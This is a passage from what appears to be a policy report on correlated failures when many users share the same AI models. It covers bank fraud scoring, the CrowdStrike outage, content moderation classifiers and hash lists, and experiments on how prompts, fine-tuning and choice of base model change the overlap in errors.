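| Hertha, all schemes (accounts found) | 44% | 49% | 10% |
| Hertha, new kinds of scheme (accounts found) | 33% | 41% | 20% |

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, reported a larger effect from its own federated experiment, in which the joint model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. In *HybridFL* (2026), joint training also did better than one party training alone, but the gap between joint training and full pooling was larger on a dataset where about one payment in 900 was fraudulent.

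All four used artificial data, which probably explains much of the spread. Roth and colleagues gave each bank clearly separated fraud types and then tested it on all of them, which makes working alone look bad. They also note that their simulated criminals don't adapt. Real criminals would, which could raise or lower the value of sharing. Criminals gain more by defeating a shared model, but once one bank reports a new method, the model can learn to recognise it for every bank. Hertha's network score helped most with patterns the models had not seen before, which suggests that the second effect matters.

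A configurability mandate needn't cause any of these losses, because a bank can keep contributing to the pool while it moves its threshold, writes rules or fine-tunes the pooled model on its own customers' data. The losses would come from a rule that broke up the pool. Federated learning keeps each bank's data separate but doesn't avoid correlated failure, because every bank ends up with the same weights.

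Project Hertha points to a better compromise. The researchers tested three ways for a bank to use the operator's score. A bank that relied on it entirely found 39% of criminal accounts, compared with 44% using its own model. Taking whichever of the two scores was higher did better, and adding the operator's score as an input to the bank's own model did best. This last method gives a bank a more accurate model that still differs from other banks' models, so the bank needs access to the score but no legal duty to use it this way. Hertha does not report whether different banks missed the same accounts, so it is unknown how different their remaining mistakes would be.

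None of these studies measures whether custom thresholds make banks' fraud losses less correlated. A first step would be to run the same past frauds through many banks' actual settings and count how many go undetected at every bank. That would not show how criminals respond, so a proper test would have to track losses for some time after banks changed their thresholds.

### Honest customers and repeated false alarms

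Femi, an honest customer, wants to send a large sum to a builder abroad, and the shared model gives the payment a fraud score of 80. If every bank blocks payments that score above 75, Femi can't avoid the mistake by using an account at another bank. With varied thresholds, some bank would let the payment through.

Criminals would also use the more lenient bank. False alarms greatly outnumber real frauds even in good systems. *Pay.UK's Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud* (2024), an announcement from the operator of the UK's retail payment systems, gives a ratio of five false alarms to each fraud caught. Suppose that ten banks together see 600 payments with a score of 80, of which 500 are honest and 100 fraudulent, and that each bank gets a tenth of them. If one bank raises its threshold to 85, it will approve 50 honest payments and 10 fraudulent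 ones. Once criminals notice, all 100 fraudulent payments may come to this bank, while most honest customers stay where they are. Two thirds of its payments with this score are then fraudulent, and it will probably lower the threshold again. The bank can't make up for the added fraud by charging criminals more, as a lenient lender can by charging riskier borrowers more interest.

Femi benefits more if banks replace the block with a further check, such as a phone call. Frontier Economics reports that some UK firms have moved from simple limits on payment size towards interventions that depend on the type of scam and the customer's risk. Honest customers would benefit even if all banks did this in the same way.

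Sharing can also spread a false alarm from one bank to another. In the system that the BIS Innovation Hub tested, the operator sends its risk score for an account to every bank affected. The banks investigate, then report what they found and whether they closed the account, and the operator retrains its model on these reports. If a bank wrongly closes a customer's account and reports the case as confirmed, the model may start to flag similar customers. The banks still make the final decision, which gives some protection if they investigate rather than just follow the score.

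It is hard to say how often several banks block the same honest customer or close that customer's accounts. Project Hertha cites reports that as many as 95% of alerts in many banks' systems are false. In its own simulation, when the operator flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flagged accounts were innocent. When it flagged enough to find 51% of the criminal accounts, 73% of the flagged accounts were innocent. Frontier found that the UK rule had increased delays and checks in some cases, mainly for riskier payments and customers, but found limited evidence of wider harm. It lists difficulty getting banking services among the costs it could not quantify. Neither study followed customers from one bank to another, so neither could count the honest people affected at several banks.

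### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Its customers install a program called a sensor, which watches each computer for signs of an attack. The sensor contains AI models, but they were not at fault. The case matters here because customers had a setting for delaying updates, and it did not protect them.

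CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went through staged testing, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent small files with new patterns of suspicious behaviour straight to customers' computers, so that the sensor could respond quickly to new threats. The version setting did not apply to these files.

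CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a sensor version released in February 2024, which defined a type of pattern with 21 fields, although the code that used these patterns supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm, because every pattern accepted anything in the 21st field and the sensor never read that value. The tests missed the problem because they used the same kind of pattern. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a pattern that required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks new files was written on the assumption that 21 values would be available, so it approved the pattern. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

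CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that connected later were safe, but it took until 29 July to bring about 99% of the Windows sensors back online. Customers who had stayed two versions behind still received the file, and their computers crashed if that older version was the February release or a later one. Customers could also choose whether the sensor should block suspicious behaviour or only observe it, but this setting could not have prevented the crash, which happened while the sensor was still comparing the pattern with the computer's activity.

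A setting protects a user only if it controls the part that fails. For instance, setting different thresholds on a pooled fraud score doesn't help users if the score stops arriving. A law requiring "configurable" security software would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, because the product already met that requirement.

CrowdStrike afterwards fixed the mismatch, began to release pattern files in stages, and let customers choose when and where to install them. Staged release protects even customers who never change a setting, so it competes with configurability as a remedy. But the new control shows that differences between users can sometimes prevent harm. A customer with a two-hour delay would have avoided the faulty file, because CrowdStrike would have withdrawn it before the customer installed it. If every customer had chosen the same two-hour delay, nobody would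 have crashed early enough to warn the others, and they would all have crashed at 06:09. A customer who delays the file also goes without protection against the newest attacks for those two hours.

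## Content moderation: different rules applied by the same classifier

Online platforms use classifiers to decide which posts to remove, hide or label. Their rules differ for good reasons, since a breastfeeding forum and a children's game need different rules on nudity. But two platforms with different rules can still make the same mistakes if they share a classifier.

Suppose Sam, a gay man, greets friends online with a slur that gay men have *reclaimed* and now use among themselves with pride or affection. A classifier that learned the word mostly from insults will probably treat the greeting as an attack. If ten platforms use this classifier, Sam's chance of posting the greeting anywhere depends on what each platform can change.

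### A score, a written policy or a choice of labels

Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives each comment a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader is to find it toxic. A platform can choose its threshold but can't change the model's weights. If a friendly greeting containing a reclaimed slur scores 0.85 and a real insult without a slur scores 0.70, no threshold allows the greeting and blocks the insult. Dialect causes the same problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) cites research showing that hate speech classifiers associate reclaimed slurs and features of African American English with toxicity.

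Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw is offering no help with moving to another service. Every platform and researcher still relying on Perspective will lose it on the same day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for fields that used its scores as a measuring instrument.

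Newer systems let the platform write the rules. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models, released in October 2025, that label content under whatever policy the user supplies. Mistral's Shieldstral (2026) works similarly. A platform could tell such a model to allow slurs that friends use affectionately. Because OpenAI published the weights, a platform can also fine-tune its models.

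These models still make many mistakes. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger one was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better on complex tasks. As with the rent rule in lending, the exception for friends never applies if the model doesn't recognise Sam's greeting as friendly.

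A platform can also express its policy through past decisions. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, which they built for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. One model turns each post into a structured summary, and the system then finds similar past cases and labels the post by a vote among their labels. To change the policy, moderators relabel the cases. In the paper's test set of 50,000 posts, a policy change altered the correct label of 10,000. Two platforms could share the summarising model and label their cases differently. But if the summary left out that a post was a joke, both would compare it with the wrong cases.

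The social network Bluesky lets readers make some moderation choices themselves. They can subscribe to labelling services run by other people, and decide whether each kind of label hides a post, adds a warning or does nothing. If one of these services wrongly labels Sam's greeting as hateful, the mistake affects only its subscribers. But a second service can't cancel the first one's label, and services with different owners may use the same model.

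Bluesky's own moderation service labels posts for everyone. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service uses software from a company called Hive for six of its nine main labels and human moderators for the other three. The researchers reviewed 1,000 random posts by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. Bluesky's service had labelled only 12% of the unsafe posts, while four general-purpose models given Bluesky's policy found between 58% and 67%. These percentages are rough because they rest on only 27 posts, but they suggest that a labelling service with a different model could catch much of what Bluesky misses. It would also raise more false alarms, since 45% to 69% of the posts that the four models flagged were safe.

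### Equally accurate models that disagree

A mandate could require each platform to train its own classifier. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) tested how much variety this might produce if nothing else changed. They fine-tuned one language model 40 times on the same data to detect toxic text, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 models that were about as accurate as the best publicly available one.

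At least two of the 35 models gave opposite answers on 34% of the test texts, including some on which all the human annotators agreed. With a second base model and 16 runs, the figure was 24%.

The 34% makes the models look more different than they are, because one dissenter among 35 is enough to count. Any two of them disagreed on only 8.3% of texts on average. That figure, together with the models' accuracy, gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes they share. When there are only two possible answers, two models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. If both have an error rate of e and they disagree on a share d of texts, each is wrong alone on d/2, so

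share of texts both get wrong = e − d/2

The publicly available model was wrong on 16.6% of texts in one dataset, ToxiGen, and 35.9% in another, Social Bias Frames. If the retrained models had the same error rates, the results are:

| Dataset | Error rate | Two models disagree | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 16.6% | 6.8% | 13.2% | 2.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 35.9% | 8.7% | 31.6% | 12.9% |

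So a second model, retrained with a new seed, would repeat 80% to 88% of the first one's mistakes. Their errors correlate at about 0.75 to 0.81, which makes ten such models equivalent to 1.2 or 1.3 independent ones. The datasets are deliberately difficult, so some of these "mistakes" may be texts with doubtful labels. Even so, retraining with a new seed is clearly a weak way to make platforms differ.

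A moderation decision that depends on the random seed is also hard to justify to the people it affects. Gomez and his co-authors compare it to a judge flipping a coin, and argue that it violates freedom of expression and fair procedure. They would not object on those grounds if the models disagreed for clear, explainable reasons. This favours varying the policy over varying the weights, because a platform can show Sam its rule against slurs but can't give a reason for its random seed.

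Models from different makers vary more. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes (2025) generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups of people and ran them through Perspective, two other moderation services and four general-purpose language models. One system could rate a sentence hateful and another rate it acceptable. The systems disagreed more about groups defined by education, class or personal interests than about those defined by race, gender or sexual orientation. Some treated slurs as harmful in almost any context, while others gave much more weight to intent. Sam would therefore do better if the ten platforms used models from several makers. However, the study used artificial sentences and measured how much the systems disagreed, not how often each was right.

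Using classifiers from several makers doesn't guarantee that any of them will interpret a post correctly. Chance and Chang tested Perspective and eight newer systems on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, used against Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the systems' agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than almost all of the systems.

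The annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the community. A platform usually can't tell this from the text, which often makes real moderation hard too. When the author's identity is the missing information, changing the policy or switching to another developer's model doesn't help the platform find it out.

### Does a new policy change the decisions?

Different policy settings make platforms moderate differently only if the model follows them. A model trained on millions of examples of "toxic" speech has learned a meaning of the word from those examples, and may keep applying it even when a platform's policy defines the word differently.

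In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) deliberately gave nine language models the wrong definition. For example, a model might label general toxic comments using a definition of hate speech that covers only attacks on groups. The swapped definitions changed between 9% and 23% of the labels the models gave with no definition. The models flagged fewer posts under narrow definitions and more under broad ones, so they did respond to the definitions, but partly as they would to a new threshold for flagging.

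The models were much worse at correcting mistakes. Adding the right definition, examples or an automatically improved prompt fixed only 35% of the errors they had made without instructions, and 21% of those made with more than 90% confidence. If the classifier labels Sam's greeting an insult with high confidence, a better-worded policy will probably not change the label.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small models, without any policy, whether to remove 500 posts about hate speech and 500 health claims. They then gave the models either a permissive or a strict policy and measured how many of the decisions that conflicted with it the models changed. The overall rates ranged from 10% to 80%.

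Those rates are hard to interpret, because they include posts where the model was right not to change. The strict health policy still allows true claims, for instance, but the study counts a model that keeps allowing them as resisting the policy. The results for posts where the policy really did call for a different answer are more informative:

| Posts where the policy called for a change | Llama 3.1 8B changed | Mistral 7B changed |
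|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts that the permissive policy allows | 67% | 82% |
| Offensive posts that the strict policy bans | 88% | 100% (of 13) |
| Partly true health claims that the permissive policy allows | 85% | 87% |
| Partly true health claims that the strict policy bans | 16% | 64% |

Both models mostly followed the policy, except that Llama hardly ever removed a health claim it had first accepted. A platform's strict health policy would have had little effect on Llama's decisions, even though the written policy would be quite different from other platforms' policies.

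Fine-tuning did not reliably help. The researchers report that training Llama on the strict hate speech policy cut its rate of change from 48% to 21%. But most of this drop came from harmless posts, which the strict policy allows anyway. For offensive posts the rate fell only from 88% to 79%.

Newer and larger models do somewhat better. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same image under different policies. For example, a medical site might allow a nude image that a family site blocks. The test has 265 images and 2,000 combinations of image and policy, and its main score counts only whether a model handles these reversals correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta with a built-in list of harms, scored 1.6.

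The researchers then trained a small model on pairs of policies that require opposite answers about the same image. It scored 72.1, and almost as high on policies it had not seen in training. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) similarly trained a text model on contradictory policies so it could not memorise one. They report that it matches or beats leading models about a hundred times its size. Whether a model follows policies therefore depends heavily on whether its maker trained it to.

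A product can accept a written policy without following it well. Chakrabarti and his co-authors list Llama Guard 4 as adjustable through its prompt. But when Majumdar and colleagues gave Llama Guard 4 Bluesky's policy, it did only a little better on random posts than with its own list of harms, and much worse than the general-purpose model it was built from. A law that only required a way to enter a policy would count Llama Guard 4 as configurable. A better test would give the model pairs of opposite policies and check that its answers change.

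Even a perfect score on that test would not show that platforms' errors differ. Suppose one platform allows reclaimed slurs, another bans all slurs, and the model ignores both policies and removes Sam's greeting everywhere. It is then wrong on the first platform and right on the second. The same decision can be wrong on both platforms only if their rules agree about the post, for example if both allow reclaimed slurs and the model mistakes the greeting for an insult. Policy-following tests measure whether the rules have any effect. To measure correlated failure, researchers would have to count how often both platforms get a post wrong when their policies treat it alike.

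Chance and Chang's experiment comes closest, because it tests whether a clearer rule helps a model recognise reclaimed slurs. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt improved the results for four systems and worsened them for two. One of the four, ShieldGemma, flagged fewer reclaimed uses, by 13 percentage points on average, but also fewer hateful ones, by 6 points. Chance and Chang interpret this as a general drop in strictness. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that the definitions helped ShieldGemma separate the two kinds of post slightly better, but much of the gain could have come from a higher threshold for flagging any post.

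### The right to a different feed

The closest legal precedent for this kind of choice is in the European Union's Digital Services Act. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each system that recommends content, at least one option that is not based on profiling. Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A platform can comply by offering a feed that shows the newest posts first.

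The duty falls on the platform, which complies even if nearly all users keep the default, just as the ten lenders kept their vendor's threshold. Requiring users to differ would mean moving some people to a feed they did not choose, which is much harder to defend when the users are private individuals than when they are banks. The article also doesn't require platforms to differ from one another, so they could all offer the same alternative.

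A different feed wouldn't help Sam either. It changes the order in which people see posts, but the same classifier still decides which posts to remove. To deal with shared moderation errors, a similar law would have to require platforms to offer a choice of moderation, as Bluesky partly does.

There is no known public count of how many people have chosen the feeds without profiling. One reason the number might be low is that an optional setting has little chance of changing behaviour if the platform keeps undoing it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom against Meta, whose apps returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to keep the user's choice.

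### When every platform should block the same file

For some material, differences between platforms' rules are plainly harmful. If nine platforms block a photograph of child abuse and the tenth doesn't, people who want to share it can use the tenth. The same problem arises when criminals look for the most lenient bank, except that here no platform has a legitimate reason to allow the image.

Platforms therefore share lists of known files. The lists contain *hashes*, short codes that a program calculates from each file, so a platform can recognise an image without storing it. With a system such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the code stays nearly the same if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain supply such lists. Once an analyst has confirmed an image, platforms can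 block copies without another moderator having to look at it, and the victim doesn't have to report it to each one.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a similar database for terrorist material. Companies need to act quickly on such material. After a gunman livestreamed an attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook said it had removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. It also shared the hashes of more than 800 altered versions with other companies, so they didn't have to find each of those versions themselves.

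Shared lists can spread mistakes just as efficiently. Evelyn Douek (2020) argues in *The Rise of Content Cartels* that this kind of cooperation can turn one company's wrong decision into everyone's, with little outside scrutiny. The danger is greatest for terrorist material, because its meaning depends on context. A news outlet and a propaganda channel may post the same clip, which has the same hash in both cases. Chakrabarti and colleagues similarly argue that hash matching in general is efficient for known violations but can't handle nuance or new contexts.

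Child-abuse images are a much clearer category, but matching files against lists of known images still produces errors. In 2022 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, drew attention to figures from LinkedIn, which had reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in half a year for files that matched known abuse images. LinkedIn's staff confirmed only 31 of the cases on review. The sample is small, and the figures don't show whether the fault lay in the list or in the matching. But if every platform using the same list had banned matched users automatically, dozens of people could have lost access to all of those platforms at once.

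A configurability mandate should exempt matching against verified lists of child-abuse images, since a platform that used a different list would only leave more of the images online. It would also need exceptions for court orders and other binding orders to remove content, and for emergencies like the Christchurch attack, when there is no time to work out separate rules.

The exemption for terrorist material should be narrower. Platforms need to share the hashes, but they don't all have to respond to a match the same way. The forum's members already decide for themselves how to respond, so a news site could send a matching file to an editor while a gaming site blocks it. A mandate could leave this arrangement alone.

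Software that searches for new abuse images doesn't need the exemption either. Like Sam's classifier, it makes predictions that can be wrong, and different models will miss different images. Platforms can all ban the same material and still benefit from looking for it in different ways, provided they share what they find and a person checks each image before it goes on the list. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the list's operator should have to tell every member, and the members should have to restore the posts and accounts they removed because of it.

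## Whether adapting a foundation model makes its errors differ

Suppose ten lenders build their loan systems on one foundation model, and each adapts it to its own business. To judge a rule requiring users to configure the model differently, a regulator would need to know how strongly the ten systems' errors correlate, and how much stronger the correlation would be if no lender had adapted the model. The closest experiments change one thing at a time, from the randomness in a model's answers to the base model. Most use test questions rather than loan applications.

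### The same model, run twice

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so two lenders using the same model and prompt can reach different decisions about Ana, the applicant with the short credit file. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is.

Let q be the chance that the model gets a particular question wrong. Two separate runs both get it wrong with probability q². Over many questions, the errors of the two runs have a correlation of

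r = Var(q) / (q̄(1 − q̄))

where q̄ is the average of q. This is Eckhardt and Lee's argument about separately written programs, applied to repeated runs of one model. If the model has a 30% chance of error on every question, r is 0. If it always gets the same 30% of questions wrong, r is 1.

Begin and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlated between separate runs of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They used questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. At a temperature of 0.3, the correlation was 0.85 and accuracy was 71%. At 1.0, the correlation fell to 0.54 and accuracy was nearly the same, at 69%. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%.

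Raising the temperature is an unattractive way for lenders to differ, because the same lender could refuse Ana on Monday and approve her on Tuesday. A lender that wants consistent decisions will choose a low temperature, and its answers will then nearly always match those of any other lender with the same model, prompt and applicant data.

### Different instructions

Giving lenders different prompts can make their decisions differ without making any one lender erratic. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and had them bet on answers in a simulated market. The correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, with no loss of accuracy.

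For each correlation r, the table gives the number of independent agents equivalent to ten such agents, and the chance that a second agent repeats a mistake the first one made. If every agent is wrong on a share e of questions, that chance is e + r(1 − e). The table uses an e of 30%, roughly the error rate in the study, so the second agent would repeat 30% of the first one's mistakes if errors were independent.

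| Ten agents | Error correlation | Worth this many independent agents | Second agent repeats a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 0.60 | 1.6 | 72% |
| Same model, ten temperatures | 0.45 | 2.0 | 62% |
| Same model, ten roles | 0.44 | 2.0 | 61% |
| Models from different makers | 0.40 | 2.2 | 58% |

Roles lowered the correlation by 0.16, which is encouraging for a mandate that covers only policies. Using models from different makers lowered it by 0.28, from an average of 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, but in a separate test without a market. The roles test had only 50 questions, repeated five times, and the agents could see the market price, which may have pulled their answers together.

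Two other studies also found that prompts matter. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. Changing the prompt produced some variety even within a single model. Ganesh (2025), in *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, describes prompts that perform about equally well overall but give very different answers in individual cases. So one lender's prompt might lead to the right answer in Ana's case when another equally good prompt leads to the wrong one.

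However, a model can give more varied answers and still make the same worst mistakes. In Casanova and colleagues' content moderation tests, better instructions rarely corrected confident errors. Assigning a role may mainly change answers that the model was already close to changing. If the model is sure that Ana is a bad risk, asking it to be a sceptic probably won't change its answer.

Prompts also have a limited effect on how varied a model's writing is. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' text and code were less varied than their training data, and that this was difficult to correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, summarise the result as a narrowing that neither new prompts nor a different temperature removed. This doesn't contradict the result for roles, because variety in writing is different from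 variety in errors.

### Telling a model to be different

A lender could also instruct the model to choose something its competitors won't. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well language models do this. They gave people and 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some players earned a reward for matching another player's answer, some for giving a different one, and some for any valid answer.

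| How often two players gave the same answer | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% |

The models in this experiment agreed less when differing was rewarded, but they were much worse at differing than people were. At these rates, ten copies of one model would form about 12 matching pairs out of a possible 45, while ten people would form about two. *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, the study of a simulated freight market, incorrectly describes the models as keeping their original similarity despite the reward.

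In their written reasoning, the models often correctly concluded that they should pick something obscure, but copies of one model tended to settle on the same obscure answer. Telling a model that it was playing against an identical copy made little difference. Giving each copy a different persona, based on the characteristics of the human players, worked better, as did having the model write a long list of valid answers and then choose from it at random. Pairing models of different kinds also reduced agreement, but these pairs still matched more often than people did.

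These games had no wrong answers, so they measure whether models can spread out on purpose, not whether their errors coincide.

Ballestero and colleagues also give an example in which different instructions would help. Two employers screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each can instruct its model to focus on the CV or the cover letter, which are equally informative but have unrelated errors. If both models focus on the same document, 69% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 73% if one focuses on the CV and the other on the letter. The different instructions help because the models then use evidence with different sources of error.

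### Retraining part of the model, or all of it

Bommasani and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether adapted models fail the same people. They measured this with H, their ratio of actual to expected joint failures.

The first experiments tested shared training data with simple models. With records of 1,000 German loan contracts, for instance, one model predicted whether a loan was good or bad, and another predicted whether it exceeded a certain amount. With US census data, three models predicted employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance. The models either all trained on the same people's records or each trained on its own random sample from the same population.

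Across three datasets and four kinds of model, using the same records generally made failures coincide more, with some exceptions. The gap shrank as the samples grew. Average error rates were nearly identical whether or not the models used the same records, so an audit of accuracy would have missed the effect. An audit by race would also have missed most of it, because H stayed close to 1 when the researchers compared racial groups rather than individuals in the census data.

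They then compared ways of adapting a foundation model. *Probing* leaves the model as it is and trains only a new final stage, which turns the model's representation into a decision. *BitFit* also changes the constants that the model adds at each step, about 0.08% of its numbers. Full fine-tuning can change all of the model's numbers. They adapted the image model CLIP to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, and also trained models from scratch for this task. They adapted the language model RoBERTa to four text tasks, including sorting news articles and detecting hate speech.

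| Method | What training changes | Shared failure, photographs | Shared failure, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Everything, from a random start | Most | Not tested |
| Probing | Only a new final stage | Middle | Most |
| BitFit | The final stage and 0.08% of the rest | Not tested | Less than probing |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything, from the foundation model | Least | About the same as BitFit |

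For photographs, models trained from scratch shared the most failures, although the component-sharing hypothesis predicts that they should share the fewest because they have no foundation model in common. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these models all picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, whereas CLIP had already learned from a much larger and more varied collection. If this explanation is right, a lender that abandons a foundation model and trains only on a narrow industry dataset could make errors more like those of its competitors.

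Among the foundation models, deeper changes did reduce shared failure. Full fine-tuning led to less of it than probing in both experiments, which fits the algebra for shared representations.

Changing 0.08% of the weights with BitFit reduced shared failure about as much as allowing all of them to change. A law that required users to retrain some minimum share of the weights, say half, would therefore add cost without necessarily making errors more different.

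These results are weaker evidence about lenders than they seem, because the models in each group did different jobs. One looked for earrings, for example, and another for necklaces. The text tasks also used different texts, so for those the researchers could only compare error rates between groups defined by gender. Ten lenders would all use the model for the same job, which probably makes their errors more alike. The toxicity classifiers that Gomez and colleagues retrained all had the same job and probably shared most of their mistakes. But they differed only in their random seeds, while real lenders would also have different records.

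Two models in Kim and colleagues' data illustrate how little an adaptation can change outside its purpose. Llama 3.2 90B Vision appears to be a text-only Llama model adapted to read images. When it and Llama 3.1 70B both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Meta wasn't trying to change the answers to these questions, so they mostly stayed the same. A lender that fine-tunes a model to write friendlier letters should likewise expect the model's credit decisions to stay mostly the same.

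### Preference training

Model makers usually train a model further before they release it. In *preference training*, the model learns from pairs of answers, each labelled to show which answer people or another model preferred. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

Begin and colleagues tested the effect of this step by comparing models just before and just after it. The earlier versions had learned only from example answers.

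| Model | Error correlation before DPO | After DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion weights | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion weights | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |
| Princeton model, 8 billion weights | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% | 59% |

The Princeton result is hard to interpret because the earlier version was barely better than chance, and random guesses don't correlate. The Tulu results are more convincing. At both model sizes, preference training made separate runs much more alike.

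Begin and colleagues conclude that preference training drives monoculture, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because every correlation in this comparison is between runs of one model. If preference training makes the model repeat the same answer to a question more often, whether right or wrong, then q moves towards 0 or 1 on every question. The formula for repeated runs then gives a higher correlation, just as it does at a lower temperature. The comparison doesn't show whether preference training would make two lenders' separately trained versions, or models from different companies, more alike.

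Testing whether preference training makes errors more or less alike would require several versions of a model, each with its own preference data, and a comparison of their errors before and after training. Preference data from one supplier would probably make the errors more alike, while data from each lender's own experts could make them differ more. A mandate that gave lenders access to the model before preference training would let them use their own experts' data, but they would then have to do costly training and safety work that the maker now does for everyone.

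### Weaknesses in the shared base

*Monoculture Robust Learning* gives a mathematical account of when retraining on the same data can help. Imagine that k lenders share a dataset and each trains its own model with its own random seed. Let q now be the chance that one such training run misjudges Ana, averaged over the datasets the lenders might have drawn and over the seeds. Let ρ be a limit on how often the verdict on her changes when the dataset changes but the seed stays the same. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

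P(all k lenders misjudge Ana) ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

With ten lenders, q at 10% and ρ at 1%, the limit is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. This is strong support for cheap retraining only if demanding assumptions hold. The decision must be yes or no, with one correct answer, and the training method must be so stable that the choice of dataset rarely affects the verdict on any given person. The limit also applies to only 90% of possible datasets in this example. For the other 10%, all ten lenders might misjudge the same person.

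The amount of data needed for such stability grows roughly with 1/ρ² or faster, which is a factor of 10,000 here, leaving aside constants and smaller terms. Giving each of the ten lenders a separate dataset takes only ten times as much data as training one lender's model, and it reduces the chance of joint failure to q¹⁰. *Monoculture Robust Learning* therefore recommends separate data unless there is another reason to want the stability.

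Separate data does not remove the dependence that comes from a shared foundation model. Let Q be the chance that an adapted model misjudges Ana, given the base model it started from. Q varies from one possible base model to another. If the lenders adapt their models independently, the chance that all k fail her is

shared base model: E[Q^k]

separate base models: (E[Q])^k

The chance that all the lenders are wrong is never lower with a shared base model than with separate ones that have the same error rates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a base model has a blind spot for people with short credit files. If it does, each adapted version misjudges Ana 90% of the time. If it doesn't, each misjudges her 5% of the time. Each lender is therefore wrong 13.5% of the time on average. With separate base models, the chance that all ten are wrong is about two in a billion. With a shared one it is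 3.5%, because a single blind spot makes each of the ten lenders likely to misjudge her.

Adapted versions tend to keep their base model's weaknesses unless the adaptation specifically addresses them. New information might do this, but more training runs can't be relied on to. A lender that adds rent records and enough examples of recent arrivals who repaid could bring Q down from 90% to a much lower figure.

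This is consistent with the celebrity photograph experiment, where models built without a foundation model shared the most failures. The calculation assumes that a separate base model is as good as the shared one, whereas the alternative in the experiment was no broad training at all. A small lender that can't build a good foundation model faces a choice more like the one in the experiment.

### Models from different makers

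The most fundamental change a user can make is to replace the base model. Toups and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence on this in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They studied commercial systems for images, speech and text on eleven datasets, and found that every available system misclassified some of the same people, so having several suppliers did not help them. When one system improved over time, it mostly helped people whom another system had already classified correctly.

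For language models, the largest comparison is by Kim and colleagues. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one at Hugging Face with 349 models and one called HELM with 71. They asked how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Observed agreement | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

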